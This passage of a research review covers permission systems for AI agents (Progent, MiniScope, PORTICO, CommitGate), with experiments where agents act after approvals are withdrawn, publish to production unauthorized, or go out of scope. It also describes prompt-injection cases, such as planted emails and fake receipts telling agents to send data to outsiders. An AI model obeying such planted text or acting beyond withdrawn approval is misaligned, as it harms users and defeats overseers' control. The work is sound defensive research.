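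A separate program, called a solver, compares the old and new rules mathematically. If the old rules already allowed every action that the new ones allow, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if that instruction misleads the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver classes the proposal as a widening of permissions, and whoever approves changes can refuse it.

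Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that plants such instructions in office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both.

Shi and colleagues configured Progent to accept every widening of permissions, to represent a careless user, so these figures don't test the approval step. The improvement came from the rules that GPT-4o had written. When they kept the initial rules fixed, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Manual review reduced the rate to zero, but they assumed the reviewer would be alert enough to reject a malicious address. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, which would limit the reviewer's work.

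A competing team has also tested Progent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that Progent did better on AgentDojo by a weighted average of 1.6 percentage points, within the two-point margin the team had set for treating the systems as equivalent. The team used handwritten rules, so the result doesn't confirm that a language model writes good ones.

### Permissions that cover a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's permissions without using a language model. The agent first submits a plan listing the operations it intends to perform. MiniScope then chooses from the permission groups, or scopes, that services already publish. It counts the operations each scope allows and picks the set of scopes that covers the plan with the lowest total.

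Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately doesn't always allow the fewest operations overall. Suppose a plan has two operations. One scope covers the first and allows three operations in all, and another covers the second and allows four others. Together they allow seven, so a third scope that covers both planned operations and allows only five is a better choice. Such alternatives are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

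More than one set of permissions may therefore qualify as "least privilege." *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose among them, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. Counting operations also treats deleting a calendar as no worse than reading one, although Zhu and colleagues note that developers can substitute a different cost.

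The user approves the chosen permissions once, for the session or permanently, or refuses them. The agent receives a session token but never the user's real credentials. Whenever the agent makes a request, MiniScope checks the permissions recorded for that session and adds the credentials only if those permissions allow the request. The user can withdraw a permission by changing the record, and the token then no longer works for the operations that permission covered. But each session uses its own copy of the permanent permissions, so withdrawing one stops a running agent from using it only if the withdrawal changes that copy too. When the session ends, MiniScope discards the copy.

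Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. They asked other models to choose the permissions for the same plans. For plans that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than MiniScope's on average, and those of Qwen3-30B, an open model, allowed more than twice as many. The researchers treated MiniScope's choices as correct by definition in this comparison.

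The method also found that six of the connectors people were using to link ChatGPT and Claude to other services requested more permissions than their features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which OpenAI described as read-only, requested permission to change and delete email.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

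MiniScope is designed to always grant enough permissions for the plan it receives, but the agent writes that plan. If a planted instruction has added a deletion to the plan, MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions that allows the deletion, and the user has to notice that it doesn't belong. MiniScope also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it already has, for example by sending a permitted type of message to the wrong person.

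### Invented tasks and needs that appear midway

All four evaluations used invented tasks. Zhu and colleagues say they would have preferred real requests, but few are public and collecting them raises privacy concerns. Noyan's 600 tasks include no attacks. The same six departments also appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned each department's habits instead of how to interpret a task. Real requests are also likely to be vaguer than those a language model writes for a dataset.

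The results can't be used to rank the systems either, because each study measured something different. Surapani and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to evaluate least privilege, and want researchers to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. An attack success rate of 1% is less impressive if users have to step in to complete a fifth of their tasks.

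More basically, the first description of a task often leaves things out. Zhou and Zhang list incomplete plans among the main reasons agents are hard to authorise. In the library update, the user's request on Monday doesn't mention a nightly job, so a classifier reading it would have no reason to grant permission to create one, and doing so would count as an over-grant. Noyan's tested version would leave the agent without the permission, Conseca would need a new request, and Progent and MiniScope would ask for approval. Asking is the most practical of these, but it relies on the user's judgment just when a planted instruction may have prompted the request for approval.

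### Permissions that stay live during the task

A well-chosen permission can still last too long. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and keeping privileges minimal throughout the work. The experiments in this section mostly address the first.

| System | What it uses to choose | What can change during the work | What ends a permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's three layers | Department and task text | Nothing, in the version tested | The end of the task, in the proposed design |
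| Conseca | Request and trusted information | Nothing | A new policy for the next request |
| Progent | Request, then results from tools | Rules narrow automatically and widen with approval | A rule change that removes it |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan | The user can approve additions | The end of the session, or withdrawal by the user |

Noyan envisages an agent that exists for only one task and shuts down when it finishes or times out, though he didn't test the shutdown. Like any permissions that last for the whole task, this agent's would stay active during the library update's 52 idle hours.

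Progent could remove a permission as soon as the agent has finished with it, since narrowing permissions needs no approval, but nothing requires the model to propose the change. In the to-do list example, the rules still allow the agent to search and read the inbox after it has read all the email it needs and only has to post the summary. Other experiments withdraw permissions at the end of each subtask.

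## Experiments that withdraw a permission when a subtask ends

*Lingering Authority*, a June 2026 preprint by Igor Santos-Grueiro of the International University of La Rioja, contains the most detailed experiments so far on ending an agent's access when a subtask ends. He defines lingering authority as a coding agent's permission to have one kind of effect on one resource, when that permission outlasts the episode it was meant for.

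Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, is a reference monitor, a program that checks every action and allows or refuses it. The language model can request access, but PORTICO controls when that access begins and ends. He calls the mechanism conventional, since leases and short-lived credentials already expire. His contribution is to make each grant also determine which actions appear on the model's menu at its next turn.

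### The task contract

Before the agent starts, its operator supplies a task contract, which PORTICO converts into four parts:

- **Initial permissions (E₀)**, which the agent has from the start.
- **Grant rules (Γ)**, which list the further permissions it may request and the conditions for each.
- **Closure rules (Λ)**, which list the events that end each grant.
- **Global denials (G)**, which nothing during the task can override.

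In the paper's running example, an agent has to add an optional timeout to a small Python project. It starts with permission to read and change the project's interface file and that file's tests, and to run those tests. The change may also affect the serialisation file, which converts data into a form that programs can store or send, so the contract lets the agent request read and write access to that file and read-only access to its tests. The contract forbids all network access, reading a note about packaging, and changing the project's list of required packages.

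### Requests, grants and handles

An agent needs two turns to get and use extra access. In the first, it names the resource and the effect it wants, and PORTICO looks for a grant rule that fits the current phase of the task. If one fits and no global denial applies, PORTICO issues the grant without yet reading or changing the resource. On the next turn, the agent's menu includes one or more handles, each of which refers to one permitted operation on one resource and works only while its grant is live. The agent then invokes a tool with the handle.

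Handles have numbers such as g0001:r1, which refers to the first resource under the first grant. The number alone doesn't give access. PORTICO looks it up in its records and checks the task, the resource, the operation and the epoch, which is the period for which the grant is live. An agent can't open a file just by remembering its path.

### Why the model can't declare a subtask finished

PORTICO accepts closing events from three kinds of source: tests that the monitor itself launched, changes of subtask or phase recorded by the workflow software, and decisions by a person who has signed in. Every grant also closes when the run ends.

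In PORTICO, the model's own statements can't end or extend a permission. If the model writes "subgoal_complete", the exact name of an event that the workflow software uses, PORTICO only logs the words as untrusted text. This prevents an agent from prolonging its access after being misled, or ending it by mistake halfway through the work.

The agent can still influence trusted events, because whether a test passes depends on code the agent writes. In the timeout task, it can't edit the serialisation tests to fake a pass, but it could leave one failing and so keep the grant live until the phase ended.

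Agents that make their own plans add another difficulty. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a delegated subtask can keep the wording of the original job but have an easier test of completion. The paper proposes requiring authorisation for changes to the plan. Without such a requirement, workflow software that copies its list of subtasks from the agent would pass the agent's claims to PORTICO as trusted events.

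### The no-stale-use condition

Let Lₜ be the set of grants that are live at step t, and let A(g) be the permissions that grant g provides. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's usable permissions at that step are

Vₜ = (E₀ ∪ the union of A(g) over all g in Lₜ) \ G

The agent can use its initial permissions and whatever its live grants provide, minus anything on the list of global denials. The condition on stale use is then

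closed(g, t) ⇒ g ∉ Lᵤ for every u > t

Once a trusted event has closed a grant, that grant can't authorize any later request. The agent can use the same file again only if its initial permissions or another live grant cover it. Closing a grant doesn't affect the permissions the contract gave the agent at the start, so if those permissions are broad, PORTICO has little to withdraw.

Santos-Grueiro argues for the condition by induction. At the start, the agent has only its initial permissions. Before each later decision, PORTICO processes any waiting events, drops the grants they close, and recalculates Vₜ from what remains. A closed grant can't return, because only a new request that matches a rule can add a grant. The condition therefore follows from the design and needs no experiment, provided that the code follows the procedure and every action passes through it.

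An action may already be running when the closing event arrives. The test system avoided this problem by processing one request at a time. A system that processes several at once would have to check the handle again immediately before the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studies approvals withdrawn between the first check and the effect.

### The timeout task step by step

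| Step | What happens | What the agent can use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task starts | The interface file, its tests and the command that runs them |
| 2 | The agent tries to read the packaging note, and PORTICO refuses | No change |
| 3 | The agent requests the serialisation file, and PORTICO issues grant g0001 | Two more handles, one to read and write the file and one to read its tests |
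| 4 | The agent edits the file through g0001:r1 | No change |
| 5 | The serialisation tests pass, and PORTICO closes g0001 before it considers another request | The initial permissions only |
| 6 | The agent tries g0001:r1 again, and PORTICO refuses it as stale | No change |

Steps 2 and 3 both involve reading a local file, so a rule that allowed or banned all file reading would get one of them wrong. After step 5, the model may still have the file's path, its contents and the old handle in its context. Closing the grant prevents further use of the file, but the agent can still repeat what it read.

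### The same grants without revocation

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that starts with the same permissions and issues the same grants at the same turns, but never takes a grant back. Comparing PORTICO with an unrestricted agent would not isolate that effect, because PORTICO also starts with fewer permissions.

The agent ran ten times with PORTICO and ten times with the version without revocation. In every run, it completed its task, stayed within scope and then tried to reread a file after the grant had closed. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the version without revocation allowed all ten. In six further cases, a fixed script used a grant once and then tried to write through the old handle. All six writes went through without revocation, and none did with PORTICO.

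The results are consistent because they follow from the design. A program that rejects closed handles will reject them every time, so ten out of ten is not an estimate of a success rate. Santos-Grueiro describes the write test as a check that the system conforms to its protocol. The experiment confirms that the code works as described. It also confirms that revocation accounts for the difference between the two versions, since they made the same decisions until the grant closed.

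In a follow-up, a language model controlled the last step. Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model for programming, used a live handle once and then received a planted instruction to use it again after closure. Two cases involved writing files, two altering a project's version-control data, and two contacting a dummy network address. The version without revocation carried out all six stale actions, and PORTICO carried out none. Here the model's behaviour is an empirical result because it could have ignored the instruction, but six cases with one model can't establish how often agents obey such instructions.

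Another comparison tested whether expired options also need to disappear from the menu. One version kept a broad menu in view but applied the same checks when the agent acted, and it too carried out none of the six stale actions. The broad menu led to more refused proposals than the menu that hid expired options in one set of four episodes (84 against 67), but fewer in a separate set of eight (39 against 48). Rejecting expired options when the agent tried to use them prevented harm, but these experiments don't show whether hiding them also saves the agent wasted effort.

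### An independent test with email

*CreepScope*, by another team, reported a similar result in October 2026. Its measure is the number of unneeded permissions the agent holds at each step, summed over all steps. For example, a workflow might read a file, change a setting and send a message, with each step needing a different permission. If the agent holds all three throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at every step, for a total of six. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it holds each permission only during its step, the total is zero.

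Issuing each permission only when an agent needs it removes excess access before the permission's first use, but not after its last. Across 12 constructed workflows, agents that held every task permission from the start averaged 26 units of excess access, and agents that collected permissions as they went averaged 13. In both cases, permissions kept after their last use accounted for 13 units.

The team also had Qwen2 7B, a small model, read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt contained a request to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12. The message went out in the nine runs where the permission to send had outlasted its step, but not in the three where the permission had ended. The model completed the required work in all 24 runs.

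That last figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers told the system exactly which permission each step needed, so it could never end one too early. The three runs of each condition also went the same way, so they count as only one case. The study supports the idea behind PORTICO but is not a replication, because it used different software and does not cite Santos-Grueiro's paper.

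### Wider tests

PORTICO's three main suites use artificial projects, with five runs of each scenario. Suite A places forbidden but tempting resources within the agent's reach. Suite B has limited coding tasks, many of which need a temporary grant. Suite C surrounds a legitimate coding job with hostile or misleading material. Santos-Grueiro ran the suites with Qwen3-Coder under five arrangements. One is a static allowlist, which is a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. Another is a sandbox, which confines the agent to its workspace and blocks some sensitive files and network traffic.

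| Arrangement | A: runs with a forbidden effect | B: tasks completed | C: tasks completed | C: runs within scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% | 100% | 69% |
| Static allowlist | 82% | 97% | 100% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 86% | 97% | 100% | 70% |
| PORTICO, initial permissions only | 0% | 21% | 94% | 100% |
| PORTICO with grants | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

The fourth row shows how much task completion depends on the grants. With only its initial permissions, the agent caused no forbidden effects but completed about a fifth of Suite B. When it could request more permissions, it completed 87%, still with no forbidden effects.

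PORTICO's zero violations are partly a result of the scoring, because the same contract specified what PORTICO had to refuse and what the scorer counted as a violation. If a contract had wrongly allowed a harmful action, PORTICO would have permitted it and the scorer would not have counted a violation. The tests of stale handles are more independent, because they used separate answer files that the monitor never read. The failure rates of the other arrangements come from observing a model's behaviour, but Suite A was full of lures, so they do not show how often it would fail in ordinary work.

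Santos-Grueiro also wrote 14 contracts for eight real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. In the main runs, the agent completed all 14 without a forbidden effect under every arrangement he tested. PORTICO therefore worked on real code, but these runs give no evidence that it made the agent safer. Three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, each tried three artificial episodes. None did anything forbidden under PORTICO or under the version without revocation. With full access, GPT-5.5 went out of scope in two of its three episodes. Gemini completed only one episode under PORTICO, but it did no better when grants stayed open, so closing them doesn't explain its failures.

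### What closure costs

In Suite B the agent completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 of 185 under the static allowlist. The runs are not independent, because the agent attempted each of the 37 tasks five times with the model set to minimise random variation. Under PORTICO it failed four tasks on every attempt, which accounts for 20 of its 24 failures, and two others on some attempts. Under the allowlist all five failures were on one task. The 19-run gap therefore comes from a few tasks, and a different set of tasks could have made it much larger or smaller.

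That gap also has several causes. The allowlist gives broad access from the start, whereas PORTICO's agent has to request access, receive enough of it and finish before it ends. An appendix sorts 80 incomplete runs by cause. In 30, PORTICO blocked harmless actions near planted material; in 20, a grant was too narrow; in 15, the agent had no way to request what it needed; and in 15, the model behaved erratically. The total is far above Suite B's 24 failures and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the breakdown is only a rough guide.

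A supplementary set of runs on the real projects, covering 42 combinations of a contract and a model setup, gives a more direct measure. The agent succeeded in 31 under PORTICO and in all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to contracts that closed grants too early, contracts with no trusted way to reopen them, and models that didn't ask for a fresh grant. The 42 results aren't independent either, since they come from only 14 contracts. But 11 fewer successes out of 42 is a substantial loss, especially as the main runs on the same projects produced no forbidden effects for closure to prevent.

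A grant can close too early if the event that ends it shows only that one check has passed, while work remains. In the timeout task, the grant might close when the serialisation tests pass, and a broader set of tests might then reveal another fault in the same file. The agent would know how to fix the fault but could no longer write there. In the library update, ending write access when the tests pass on Monday usefully prevents the agent from changing the code during the 52 idle hours. But if the user comes back on Wednesday with a bug that the tests missed, the agent needs its access back.

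### Reopening a grant

Leaving every grant open would avoid these failures but bring back the lingering authority. Santos-Grueiro proposes reopening access only after a new trusted event, such as a person's approval, the start of a new phase or a change of subtask that the monitor can observe. The agent's own statement that it needs the file again would not be enough. In the library update, the user's bug report on Wednesday could be that event, and the new grant could cover just the faulty file. If a contract routinely closes too early, whoever writes it could divide the work into smaller episodes.

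*ToolFence* (2026) describes a way to handle such requests. When the system refuses a call because the task lacks permission for it, it can record the call as a proposal, including the exact inputs and the current stage of work. The host program or a separate language model reviews the proposal. If the reviewer approves, the system adds a permission limited to that task and a set number of uses, and the agent has to submit the call again. A successful call counts toward the limit, while a call that verifiably never ran does not.

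*ToolFence* uses this route for steps that the original plan left out, but it would also suit a grant that closed too soon. The reviewer could approve one specific action, such as a change to the serialisation file after a failed test, without restoring everything the old grant allowed. Like Progent's approval step, the route depends on an alert reviewer. Santos-Grueiro hasn't measured how many of the 11 lost successes a reopening route would recover, or how often it would let an attack through.

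### Contracts and actions outside the monitor

PORTICO inherits any mistake in its contract. Santos-Grueiro tested this by altering the contract for the timeout task. When he removed the rule for the serialisation file, the agent couldn't finish. When he added a rule for the packaging note instead, PORTICO allowed the forbidden read. Eight templates were enough to produce the contracts for his 70 artificial episodes, and they reproduced 35 of 36 structures in a test on held-out contracts. PORTICO needs a contract for every task, so it is a large omission that he didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

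*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, found that every enforcement system, including PORTICO, relies on a trustworthy author to write a correct policy. None of the papers studies what happens when a hurried author grants too many permissions.

Some actions can bypass the monitor. PORTICO inspects shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs, and refuses those it can't classify unless someone approves them. Its audit covered only the commands that appeared in the experiments. A program that PORTICO allows may also do things that PORTICO doesn't inspect. In the timeout task, for example, the agent is allowed to edit and run the interface tests. Code in the test file could open the serialisation file without a handle, unless the operating system's restrictions prevented it. PORTICO relies on an underlying sandbox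 to handle such cases.

### Replies and follow-up work

No independent team appears to have rerun PORTICO's experiments. Rashidi's survey contains no new tests, but he notes that the access-control papers he reviewed all use attacks their own authors devised, and that none compares its system with a sandbox design on a shared benchmark. He suggests using an existing benchmark of agents that do more than their users asked. In about 7,500 runs of 500 scenarios, researchers found that removing a sentence stating the limits of the job raised the share of Claude Code's runs with unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. Replaying those runs through PORTICO would measure how many such actions it stops. Closure could catch an unrequested action only if the relevant grant had already ended, so an agent that oversteps during a subtask would be harder to stop.

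Two later papers address gaps in the design. In *When Does Authorization End?* (2026), Santos-Grueiro argues that blocking future use of a grant doesn't stop work already started under it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), which cites the PORTICO paper, covers grants that an agent has passed to others.

The other direct reply is a July 2026 blog post, *Lingering Authority and Revocable Capabilities*, which compares PORTICO with Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. It contains no new experiment, and it wrongly claims that PORTICO's tests showed hidden menus to be necessary. The version with the broad menu also blocked every stale action. More usefully, the post reports that write access to a folder in Codex CLI lasts for the whole session, with no rule to end it when a subtask is complete.

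The post recommends giving a risky subtask to a helper agent with its own narrow permissions, which disappear when the helper finishes. That needs no new software, but the length of the access again depends on the model's own judgment, here the helper model's judgment of when it has finished.

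## Experiments in which an approval changes before the work takes effect

PORTICO's test system handled one request at a time, so a grant could not close between the check and the action. A service that many people use at once lacks this protection. Suppose the user approves merging the library update into the main version of the project at four o'clock on Wednesday. The agent reads the approval and starts a final test run. At ten past four, the user notices a mistake in the new code and withdraws the approval. The tests pass at half past four, and the agent merges the update.

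Santos-Grueiro studies this gap in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a July 2026 preprint, since revised. He wants systems to check authority at the commit point, the last moment when they can refuse a lasting effect such as a merge or a changed customer record. He cites seventeen security advisories about approvals that failed in released products, and the rest of his evidence comes from experiments and proofs.

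Programmers have long known a related fault, in which a program checks a file and then uses it after someone has changed it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this fault in language-model agents and used a benchmark of 66 tasks. Its three countermeasures together reduced the fault only from 12% to 8% of runs. A withdrawn approval is harder to detect because the file or record may be exactly as the agent left it, in which case comparing it with an earlier copy would not reveal the withdrawal.

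An approval can also become outdated without being withdrawn. If two agents each check a shared budget before either spends from it, both may get permission to spend the same money. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats an "allow" decision as valid only for the records it was based on and the effect it authorizes.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, requires the exact effect to have at least one complete and current justification at the commit point. A justification can have five parts. The last column shows how they apply to the merge.

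| Part | What it requires | For the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone entitled to approve has done so and has not withdrawn it | The user's approval still stands |
| Current facts | The facts behind the approval still hold | The branch contains the code the user reviewed |
| Finished dependencies | The earlier steps are complete | The tests have passed |
| Exact match | The approval covers precisely this change | It names this merge, not just "changes to the project" |
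| Permitted path | The run making the change may still make it | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

Every policy must require a live grant and an exact match. Whoever writes the policy decides which other parts matter for each kind of change.

The parts also have to belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro explains why with the example of a support ticket, where two people can approve changes. One person gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, the other person gives approval 4 but later withdraws it. Approval 3 remains in force.

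| Justification | Is its approval live? | Ticket version it covers | Does it permit a change to version 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | No |
| Approval 3's grant with approval 4's version | Yes | 8 | No, though each part passes on its own |

A system that checked each part separately would find a live approval and the correct version number, so it would allow the change even though nobody currently approves a change to version 8. Commit-time authorization rejects the mixture because its parts carry different identifiers. If approval 4 were still live, commit-time authorization would still reject the mixture but would accept approval 4's own justification.

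*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) similarly requires a single live lease to cover everything an action does. Otherwise, two narrow leases could together permit something that neither was meant to allow. Santos-Grueiro's rule also covers the facts behind each approval. When he removed the identifier check from a test system, the system applied a change with a mixed justification. He constructed that case, so it doesn't show how often mixed justifications occur in practice.

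An agent can also invalidate an approval by its own actions. In a test with LangChain, a framework for building agents, all five models put two changes to a ticket into one message, and a person approved both when the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second no longer applied. LangChain's own approval step let the second change through in all five cases, while the protected version refused it each time.

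### Checking and changing in one step

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, checks twice. Before a request reaches the service, it picks a complete justification from those available. The service then checks again while holding a lock on its records, and makes the change before releasing the lock. If a withdrawal arrives before the service takes the lock, the service refuses the request. A later withdrawal waits until the change is done.

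The service's own check is what stops unauthorized changes. In 96 scripted runs on three small services, a check of the resource just before the write let through 9 of 12 unauthorized changes. A service that checked every condition under its lock refused all 12 and allowed all 12 authorized changes, with or without CommitGate in front of it. CommitGate's early check avoids some wasted requests and can report which evidence is missing.

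When the approval and the ticket are stored in different services, locking the ticket service's records doesn't stop someone from withdrawing the approval. In another 300 runs, Santos-Grueiro kept the ticket at version 7 and changed only the approval.

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after a successful check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
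| Check that the ticket is unchanged | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ask the approval service again | Refused | Change applied |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

Checking authorization again before a write narrows the gap between check and write but doesn't close it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, found the same on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. When they checked authorization in a separate place and forced changes to fall between the check and the write, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe. When changes came at random times, at most 0.5% were. So the gap may seldom cause harm by accident, but someone who can choose when a change happens could exploit it far more often.

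### A reservation that can outlive its approval

A reservation is a single-use permission that the approval service issues for one exact change. It specifies the approval, the change, the ticket's version and an expiry time, and carries a number that the ticket service accepts only once. The ticket service marks the reservation as used in the same step that changes the ticket.

The ticket service checks a reservation without calling the approval service again, so a reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn. In a scripted test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was due to expire at tick 12. The approver withdrew the approval at tick 11. The ticket service would still have accepted the reservation at tick 12, but would have refused it at tick 13.

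There is a limit to how long this can last. If τ is the reservation's lifetime and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, then

time from issue to use ≤ τ + 2ε

The clock error counts twice because each service has its own clock. In the worst case, the approval service's clock is ahead by ε, so it sets the expiry ε too late, and the ticket service's clock is behind by ε, so it applies the expiry another ε late. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, an approver who withdrew immediately after issue might have to wait 10.2 seconds to be certain that the permission had expired.

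A shorter reservation reduces that wait but may expire before the agent can use it. When sixteen workers on two cloud machines changed different tickets, 96.75% of changes succeeded with a 100-millisecond reservation and practically all succeeded with a 300-millisecond one. In an earlier test on one desktop computer, almost no changes finished within 100 milliseconds because the client program itself took about a third of a second. When all sixteen workers tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded however long the reservation lasted, because its change moved the ticket to a new version.

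For an urgent withdrawal, even a few seconds may be too long. Santos-Grueiro says immediate revocation needs either reservations that the approval service can cancel or a commit that both services coordinate. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a design that checks for revocation again at the final effect. When Santos-Grueiro ran its published code, it refused a permit whose approval had been withdrawn, but it applied a permit for version 7 to a ticket at version 8. CommitGate's reservations are better at catching version changes but worse at catching withdrawn approvals.

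When a reply is lost, *AID-Guard* (2026) allows one replacement reservation. To avoid making the change twice, the system must first establish that the original had no effect and can no longer have one. In a small test, the prototype made 13 live changes without an unauthorized effect.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro checked his argument with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The main theorem is that every change the service records had a complete, current justification at the moment of the change. Another proves that a reservation works only once, only for the change it names, and only within the time limit above. The theorems hold under these assumptions:

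- Every protected write goes through the service that does the checking.
- The check and the write happen as one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters to authorization.
- The clocks stay within the stated error.

The stronger result, that a live approval was given at the current version, also requires that the services issuing approvals are honest, that they give each justification a unique identifier, and that nobody can forge their signatures.

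The proofs include counterexamples that show why the assumptions are needed. If even one program can write directly to the ticket database, an unauthorized change can occur and the theorem no longer applies. The proofs cover a model of the system, not the Python code that ran in the experiments, and they leave out crashes and policy changes. Neither of the two prototypes that used reservations fully met the honesty condition, so the stronger result doesn't apply to them.

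The source of a version number also matters in practice. Zheng and colleagues compared two checks that refuse a write if the record's version has changed. One used the version the language model wrote in its request, and the other used the version the software had recorded when the model read the record. The check based on the model's number let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, and the check based on the software's number let through none. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the record had since changed to the same wrong number the model had given, so the check passed.

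### Whether agents notice a changed approval

If agents reliably noticed when an approval no longer held, the check at the service would matter less. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using 18 tasks on local services and five models. The models were the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each agent had instructions to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held.

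After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. Sometimes the agent got no signal, sometimes the result of its preparation included a factual notice of the change, and sometimes the agent had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs without protection had the agent complete its task through an unauthorized change.

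| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's denominators are smaller because Anthropic's service refused 107 of Fable's 288 runs in this study. The refusals came from a filter for cyber misuse that also catches harmless security work. The service refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a fair sample. If all 36 assigned runs in each column were counted, the counts would be 18, 0 and 17, which include one more run in which the agent made its unauthorized change before a refusal.

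The first column overstates how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 cases, nothing they could read would have revealed the change, so any agent that finished its task did so without authority. In the other 14, an ordinary read or wait would have revealed it, but GPT still completed 8 without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable's provider answered 11 of those 14, and Fable completed 6 of them without authority.

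Notifying the models of the change helped much more than giving them a status tool to check for it. GPT used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet used it in only 12 and Qwen never did. The notice also had to arrive before the model sent the final write. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining failures, it sent the preparation and the final write together, so no notice could reach it in between.

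Santos-Grueiro wrote the tasks himself and ran each only once per condition. The difference between no signal and a notice is still too large to dismiss, and it holds when he compares only pairs of runs that were identical up to the change. With the notice, unauthorized completions fell from 17 to 0 in 20 such pairs for GPT and from 29 to 0 in 34 pairs for Sonnet.

Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate study, each model saw the result of a validity check and had to commit or abort, with no chance to check again. Neither model could have replaced a check at the service. GPT committed only 4 of the 215 changes the check had marked invalid, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Qwen committed all 54 valid changes, but also 207 of the invalid ones.

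### Publishing code after the approval has gone

In the coding study, agents worked from editing code through to publishing it. In two tasks, they had to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library. A release service outside the agent's sandbox held separate approvals for production, where users would get the code, and for staging, another place to publish a release. Agents had instructions to publish to staging if they had lost approval for production.

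GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice under every condition, for 12 runs per condition. In one condition, the owner silently withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. The release service checked that the code and its destination were as expected, but not whether the approval still stood. In all 12 runs, the agent published to production. When the service also checked the approval, no run with a withdrawn approval published, and all 12 runs with a valid approval still did.

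After the refusal, the agents published to staging in 11 of the 12 protected runs and stopped in the other. None had checked the status before trying production. The fallback worked because someone had approved it in advance and written it into the instructions, so the result doesn't show how agents would behave without an approved fallback. The two open models rarely got as far as publishing, so they provide little evidence.

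The wording of a refusal may affect whether an agent retries an unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues refused requests from four small open models after a change had made the requested action unsafe. When the message reported only that the version had changed, and the model got a possibly outdated copy of the record, it tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. When the message identified the failed condition and gave its current value, the model tried again 1.6% of the time. The service would have blocked those attempts too, but an agent given the reason for a refusal can look for a permitted alternative.

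### Task success does not show authorization

All 12 unauthorized publications in the coding study contained working code that passed the tests, so a developer who judged the agents only by test results would have counted all of them as successes.

Santos-Grueiro found the same problem with τ-bench, an established benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer. He took three of its retail tasks (changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order), added an approval that the customer's account needed, and withdrew that approval just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full credit. Qwen managed one such run, with the same result. When Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet looked up the approval's status and saw the withdrawal, none made the change.

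The scorer compares the final database with the expected one. Santos-Grueiro kept his approval records outside that database, so the scorer could not have detected the violations. This limitation is a fair criticism of using such scores as evidence of authorized behaviour, but not of the benchmark itself, which was built to measure something else.

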